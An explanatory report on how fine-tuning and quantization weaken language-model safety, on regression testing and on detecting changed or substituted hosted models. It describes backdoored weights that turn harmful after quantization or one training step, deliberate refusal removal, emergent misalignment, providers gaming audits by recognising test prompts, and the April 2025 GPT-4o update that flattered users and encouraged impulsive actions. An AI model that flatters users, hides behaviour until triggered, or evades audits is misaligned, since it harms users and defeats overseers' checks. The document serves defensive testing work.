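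Fine-tuning does not always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only a Llama model with 1 billion weights was less safe on average. Seth and colleagues trained for one pass, so they may have measured their models when safety was near its lowest.

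*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among published medical models, UltraMedical was safer than the model it was built from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals because it rewards the model for answering. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions that the models would previously have refused. The models then complied with far more harmful requests, unless they could fit the training examples by learning a narrow exception. Ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect. Filtering harmful text out of the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

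Developers can often restore refusals after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues tried three repairs on the small Llama model that refused only 13.6% of harmful requests after training on code. Adding back a weight change associated with safety raised the rate to 68.0%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects refusals raised it to 89.0%, and training the finished model away from harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. That is well above the original model's 78.1%, so the repaired model might also refuse harmless requests. Repairs can also damage other abilities, and one method reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero.

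### Deliberate removal of refusals

Some people, such as the makers of "uncensored" models, remove refusals on purpose. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen and Llama models unsafe, and all three produced models that scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance on two benchmarks. Accidental loss is usually less complete, but the size of a drop doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because the small Llama model lost most of its refusals after ordinary training on code.

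A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may not know how the supplier trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) therefore tested public models whose safety had been damaged by accident and others that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can detect either problem. The supplier's documentation may explain the cause, but a supplier who removed refusals without saying so may have hidden other changes.

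### Conversion to lower precision

People who quantize a model often check only that its answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for GGUF files, changed refusals by less than 3 points, but one of the six models in that format still failed the paper's overall safety check.

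Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 3B in a different test. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

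Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors changed the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors appeared to reverse the change in behaviour, and halving them still reduced the Llama model's compliance by 5.8 points. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding in a particular file. Nothing Kaya measured predicted which files would change, although none of the 8-bit versions changed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

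Even the name of the conversion method is a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate for harmful requests 22.7 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no clear change. The two tests used different prompts, and the conversions may also have differed. The choice of model can affect refusals more than its precision does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit conversion reduced one Qwen model's refusals of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, but the five models' refusal rates at the higher precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

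An attacker can also exploit quantization. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who designed weights that behave well at full precision and badly after conversion. A test of the full-precision file would miss this attack, so testers should use the file that people will run.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, which makes a model help people who ask for something harmful. An emergently misaligned model can give hostile answers to ordinary questions, so a test made up only of harmful requests could miss the problem.

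Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. The effect may also be less common than the original experiment suggested. Its headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards, while the 48 questions they had chosen in advance gave 6%.

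Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misbehaviour appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. But they treated a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the version trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small difference.

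Later work disagrees about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. In that study, a few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but mostly because of a difference in the length of the example answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three countermeasures reduced the misbehaviour, but some still appeared in particular contexts. The cause is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different models and data.

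### The regression test

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Promptfoo recommends always running one on a fine-tuned model and its base. A careful version has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. They should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, ordinary questions, and requests specific to the model's job.
2. Decide how large an increase in failures is acceptable before seeing any results.
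3. Run both models with the same prompts, chat template, system instructions, temperature and length limit, and collect several answers to each prompt.
4. Grade all the answers in the same way, without telling the grader which model wrote them.
5. Compare the failure rates separately for each group of prompts.

The comparison needs harmless requests as well, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Job-specific prompts can show damage that general benchmarks miss. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

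A tester should compare the models' overall rates of unsafe answers and give little weight to any single answer. In Kaya's tests, conversion to 8 bits changed the safety grade on 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate, because about as many answers became safer as became less safe. Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces this noise if the model chooses its words partly at random.

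The acceptable increase depends on how often the earlier model fails. If Promptfoo's 5% threshold is in percentage points, a model whose failure rate rose from 2% to 5% would pass, even though it fails two and a half times as often as the earlier model.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect exactly that rise. Let p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05 be the two failure rates. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With 80% power, it detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately:

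n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. With these failure rates:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

With only 100 prompts per model, the test would detect the change about one time in five. The published percentages for the loan model's fair-lending test are all consistent with a set of 24 prompts. If the test used 24, the reported fall in refusals from 8.3% to zero was a fall from two refusals to none, which could easily be chance. Biased answers would have risen from 16 to 23, which is stronger evidence of a real change.

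The 585 prompts must be independent. Ten answers to each of 60 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 600 different prompts, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. Slight rewordings of one request have the same problem.

The formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated. If both models receive the same prompts, the tester can compare each pair of results, which often requires fewer prompts. For example, if 3.5% of prompts newly fail and 0.5% newly pass, about 350 prompts are enough. Kaya used this method on the Llama model. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 worked only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit version, a difference of (54 − 13) / 400, or about 10 percentage points.

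### Errors by the grader

The calculation also assumes that the grader is always right. If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, a model with a true failure rate p will appear to fail at this rate:

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, true failure rates of 2% and 5% would appear as about 3.8% and 6.4%. The difference between the models shrinks and the noise grows, so the tester would need about 1,080 prompts per model instead of 585.

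If a grader makes different mistakes on the fine-tuned model and the earlier one, testing more prompts won't correct the comparison and will only make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Their automatic grader rated many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives a criminal no help.

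Automatic graders can also misjudge the size of a real change. For Qwen2.5 3B, Kaya's automatic grader found a 6.2 percentage point increase in harmful replies, while human labels put the increase at 19.4 points. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the length limit cut off just as the model began to comply. Kaya alone labelled the replies, and the human estimate is imprecise, but both methods showed an increase.

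Checking every answer by hand takes a lot of work, so Kaya concentrated on cases where the automatic grader had labeled the two models' answers differently and added a random sample of the rest. Kadadekar used a second language model as a grader. It agreed with the first on 89.9% of answers and left the main findings unchanged, but two language models may make the same mistakes.

### Hair-Trigger Alignment

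A model that passes a regression test may still become unsafe the next time somebody trains it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proved that no test of the model's answers can rule this out.

They define safety by a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a prompt x and an unacceptable answer y. A model f is safe if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. One training step then changes its weights from θ to θ⁺:

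θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

V is the new training data, L measures the model's error on that data, and α is the size of the step. A model is robust if it remains safe after one such step for any α. The theorem covers any non-empty O and V, subject to some technical conditions. It states that a safe model need not be robust, and that black-box tests, which use only a model's answers, cannot distinguish a robust model from a fragile one even with unlimited prompts.

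The proof uses the fact that different weights can give identical answers. Consider two tiny models that multiply their input by two weights in turn. Model A has the weights 1 and 1, and model B has 10 and 0.1. Both return exactly the number they receive, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on the same example, with an input of 1 and a correct answer of 0, using squared error and a step size of 0.02:

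- Model A's weights become 0.98 and 0.98, and its answer to the input 1 falls from 1 to 0.96.
- Model B's weights become 9.998 and −0.1, and its answer falls from 1 to about −1.

The same training had very different effects because the size of each weight's change depends on the other weight. Bakman and colleagues show that in a larger network, someone can choose the weights so that the model gives a particular forbidden answer after the training step. They also prove that the amount of hidden misbehaviour can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

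The theorem proves that fragile models can exist, and the experiments show that people can make them. Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to answer safely at first, but unsafely after a training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests in AdvBench, which the researchers had not used in training.

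| Data for the single training step | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The original Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another set of general instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Before the step, the fragile model looked almost as safe as the ordinary one. After the step, other versions began to give dishonest answers or reveal information they had previously withheld. But the effect largely disappeared when the new data was very different from the Alpaca examples, as the maths problems were. The method also failed when the researchers trained and tested the models with a step ten times smaller.

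The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile, but a malicious publisher could make one and release it for others to fine-tune. Unlike the models in the proof, the experimental models did not behave identically to safe ones, so a more thorough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could train the model to pass any known benchmark.

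The practical response is to test the model again after every change, including fine-tuning and quantization, using the final files and settings. Before adopting a base model, a company could also fine-tune a trial copy and test it. The trial should use data like the company's own, since a single training step on maths problems would have revealed little about the fragile Llama model.

Retesting a model after fine-tuning covers only the version tested, and a developer who publishes weights can't test every version that other people will make from them. The new test can also miss a hidden trigger. Because it measures change from the earlier model, it won't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as the loan model's biased answers, which were already common before fine-tuning. Customers of a hosted model may not know when to retest, because the provider can update it without telling them.

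## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, and detecting changes in hosted models

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

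The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

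Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users who ask for harmful help, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

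The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and the company had already trained the model partly on what users liked. A flattering model could do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

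### Faults in Anthropic's service

A hosted model's answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's infrastructure that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
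- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
- An update to the code that chooses each token exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for the hardware. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

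In April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a similar account about its programming tool. In March the company had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make it respond faster, and had told users about the change. A later change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it on every turn after that. In April an instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at programming. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests run afterwards showed a 3% drop on one of them.

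None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, so a customer who tested the API every day would have found nothing wrong, even though people who used the same models through Claude Code were getting worse results. OpenAI's update was to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a test of another GPT-4o service might have missed it. A tester has to query the same service that people use, with the same settings.

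### Changed, substituted or less safe

A customer can detect a change in a hosted model by comparing new outputs with earlier ones from the same service. Detecting substitution, where the provider secretly serves a model other than the one it advertises, requires comparing outputs with those from a trusted copy of the advertised model. To determine whether the model has become less safe, somebody has to grade the content of its answers.

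Whether a hosted model has changed, whether it is the model the provider names, and whether it is safe can have different answers. The April 2025 update changed ChatGPT's model, but OpenAI still called it GPT-4o. Anthropic's faults altered outputs even though the right models were running. A provider that replaces a model with a cheaper, equally safe one misleads its customers but doesn't put them in more danger.

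A change can also make a model safer, for example if the provider trains it to resist a new jailbreak. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on 500 harmless instructions and, separately, on 500 harmful questions and answers. Their test for changed outputs detected both kinds of training within one pass through the data. Harmless training can also weaken refusals, as the previous section explained, but the test does not show whether it has.

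Detecting a change is still useful because it tells the customer when to run a safety regression test. By then the provider has usually withdrawn the old version, so the customer has to save graded answers from it in advance.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that the model has changed. A customer can test for a change by collecting two large sets of answers and checking whether both could have come from the same probability distribution.

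One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a function k that measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If x and x′ are random answers from one source, and y and y′ are random answers from the other, then:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

E means the average over many random pairs. The formula compares how similar answers are within each source with how similar they are between the two sources.

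Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The service answered "yes" 70% of the time last month and 50% of the time this month. Two answers from last month match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from this month match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An answer from last month matches one from this month with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

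The difference between real samples is almost never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. A permutation test estimates this. The tester pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets, calculates the difference between the sets, and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, the tester usually concludes that the sources differ.

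Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this method for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), typically using 25 prompts and 50-token answers. They showed that it could flag public services whose outputs differed from those of the published weights. But the method needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repeated prompts.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The prompts can be ordinary questions from real users, so they do not stand out. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model to run locally, which limits the method to open-weight models. The test has five steps:

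1. Send n different prompts to the service and save one answer to each. The researchers used 100 prompts.
2. Generate m answers to each prompt with the trusted copy. They used 100 here too.
3. Score every answer. For each token, the trusted copy ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least likely, and the tester records the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of words the trusted copy would rarely choose gets a high score.
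4. For each prompt i, find where the service's answer falls among the local ones:

   rᵢ = (number of lower local scores + Uᵢ × number of equal local scores) / m

Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
5. Check whether the n values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the advertised model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers. For example, suppose that six of the tester's ten local answers to a prompt score lower than the service's answer, two score the same and two score higher. If U is 0.5, then r = (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.7.

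The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up how far the values are from perfectly even spacing. With r₍₁₎ as the smallest value and r₍ₙ₎ as the largest:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the service's values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is about 0.02, which gives no sign of a difference. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.61. This is above the 5% significance threshold for four prompts, roughly 0.44, so the tester would conclude that the service's answers do not come from the trusted model.

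Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected substitution as the share of substituted answers rose from 0 to 100%, and averaged the results. A test that could not detect substitution would score about 0.05, because it was allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. Hidden jailbreaking instructions were easy to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Scores for 4-bit versions of three models ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, but scores for 8-bit versions ranged only from 0.05 to 0.13. A provider could therefore probably switch to 8-bit weights without failing the test.

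They also tested a small Llama model served by two commercial providers, Nebius and Novita. The test flagged it in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively, compared with 9% when the same model ran on a different local graphics processor. The providers' outputs clearly differed from the reference, but the test could not show why.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs report the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 85%, the model will usually still choose it, but the change is immediately visible in the reported probability.

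Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the top probabilities. Identical requests do not always return identical numbers, so the researchers averaged several for each token. If aᵢ is the average for token i in the first period, bᵢ the average in the second, and K the number of tokens observed, then:

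S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_K − b_K|) / K

Suppose two tokens have averages of −0.1 and −2.5 one week and −0.3 and −1.9 the next. Then S = (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4. A permutation test shows whether a difference this large exceeds the usual fluctuation.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning on one example, although it did worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

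The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is one model served by one provider.) They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to stay the same. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. At least one was probably just a minor change to the tokenizer, because the probabilities from a Chutes endpoint stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed.

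The main limitation is access to probabilities. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A provider can also stop offering them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap alternative that needs only the model's text output. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose its most likely token, and searched for prompts where two tokens were almost exactly tied. Tiny variations in the calculation make the reply to such a prompt switch between the two tokens. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the reply then settles on one token. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints.

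The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is explained in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The company had disclosed this substitution, at least to customers who read the changelog.

### Why honest services differ

A hosted model's answers can differ from those of a trusted copy even when the provider is honest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services with the random choice of words turned off. The answers never exactly matched those from a local copy. Graphics processors and software differ slightly in how they round numbers, and the rounding can also depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost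 equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs and all the text after it.

Providers also make choices that affect the outputs more. They may store the weights at lower precision, use a different default temperature, penalise repeated words or add a hidden system prompt. Even formatting can cause a false alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MMD flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, MMD flagged the model in 21% of trials.

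*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for such differences. Its test assumes that an honest provider's settings make answers across the whole batch slightly more or less probable under the advertised model, while a substitute model should produce a few very improbable answers.

The test runs a trusted copy of the model on each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the average surprisal the copy would expect at that point, and σₜ² the variance, an answer of L tokens gets this score:

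z = [(s₁ − H₁) + (s₂ − H₂) + … + (s_L − H_L)] / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_L²)

The test then finds the temperature at which the average score for the whole batch is closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and chose the highest threshold that any of them needed. For short answers from one Qwen model, the threshold was 7 answers out of 200.

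Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. They required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for each, and the highest was 6.9%. They then simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests per test, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings, and the median was 99%. Each 200-request test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

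The test performed worst when the substitute was very similar to the advertised model. When the developer's own platform served the previous Qwen release with its default settings, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The detection rates come from simulations that mixed real answers from the substitute with locally generated answers from the genuine model, so they do not measure success against a provider that was actually cheating.

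The rank-based test and MMD detected none of the 10% substitutions in the same study. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests to accept the same range of honest settings, which required much higher thresholds. They also developed the competing method, but their comparison shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it must avoid accusing honest providers.

Choosing the list of honest settings also requires judgement. When the researchers left penalties for repeated words off the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. Another endpoint openly added a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on whether the customer wanted the model without added instructions.

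### Providers that mix models or recognise tests

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. If it serves a substitute for a fraction q of requests, chosen at random, customers see this mixture:

P_mixed = (1 − q) × P_advertised + q × P_substitute

When only a fraction q of answers is substituted, the difference from the advertised distribution is proportional to q, and MMD² is proportional to q². If complete substitution gives an MMD² of 0.08, substituting 10% of answers gives only 0.0008, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of a large Llama model's answers came from an 8-bit version, MMD detected the substitution in only about 5% of trials, no better than chance. API-TAIL does better here because it tests for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average.

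An accidental fault can create the same kind of mixture. In early August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, so a test of 100 independent requests would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Actual requests were not independent, because once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up requests there too. One customer could therefore have had repeated problems while another had none.

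A provider can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Public benchmarks and questions such as "What model are you?" are easy to recognise. The single letter "x" is also a conspicuous prompt, and a provider could save the old probabilities for it and keep returning them. Providers can also block such tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which prevented the one-token test there.

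The rank-based test and API-TAIL both have the advantage of using ordinary prompts, which are harder for a provider to recognise as tests. But Zhu and colleagues did not try the rank-based test against a provider that knew how it worked. Such a provider could use the substitute model only for prompts where that model's answers would look normal.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably catch a determined provider. They suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program and weights it is running. Customers could then verify a hosted model much as they verify a downloaded file by its hash. On one graphics processor handling 64 simultaneous requests, the protected environment reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. However, the provider has to agree to install it, and a dishonest provider has little reason to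 do so.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable for a single test, but a customer who tests daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Hourly tests of 189 endpoints at the same 5% level would produce about 227 false alarms a day (189 × 24 × 0.05).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For daily tests over a year, the level is 0.05 / 365, or about 0.0137%. This limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, but it also makes each test less sensitive.

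Suppose the original daily test detects a particular change 80% of the time. If the test is one-sided and its result follows a normal distribution, the change moves the average result by 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations. The stricter level requires a result above 3.64. The daily chance of detection is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.64 − 2.487 = 1.15, or about 12%, and the customer waits about eight days on average for an alarm.

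Another remedy is to wait for several positive results in a row. The table compares the rules for the same change.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| One result at the 5% level | About 18 a year | 1.25 days |
| One result at the 0.0137% level | One in about 20 years | 8 days |
| Three results in a row at the 5% level | One in about 23 years | 4.8 days |

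In this example, waiting for three results is faster than the Bonferroni correction and causes slightly fewer false alarms, but it can't detect a change that lasts less than three days. ChatGPT's sycophantic version was in full use for only about three days before OpenAI started to withdraw it. A change that large might have given a positive result every day, but the alarm would still have come at about the time of the withdrawal.

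The calculations assume that each day's result is independent. If the customer compares every new sample with the same small baseline, and that baseline is unusual, the test may raise a false alarm day after day. Three positive results in a row would then be weak evidence that the model had changed. A large baseline, collected over several days, reduces this risk.

Researchers who monitor real services also accept some delay. In their daily tests, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the outputs had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. In their hourly tests, they compared each set of 24 measurements with the previous 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They also ignored differences that were small in absolute terms. The 12-standard-deviation threshold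 should prevent most false alarms, but it can hide real changes, and nobody can count either kind of error without the providers' records.

Customers can avoid most of the delay by sending more prompts. In the example above, about 3.2 times as many prompts a day would restore the 80% detection rate at the stricter level ((3.64 + 0.842)² / 2.487² ≈ 3.2). The extra expense is trivial for a test of token probabilities that costs 14 cents a year. A safety regression test costs far more because somebody has to grade the answers, so it makes sense to run it when the cheaper test raises an alarm, and also at longer regular intervals in case the cheaper test has missed a change.
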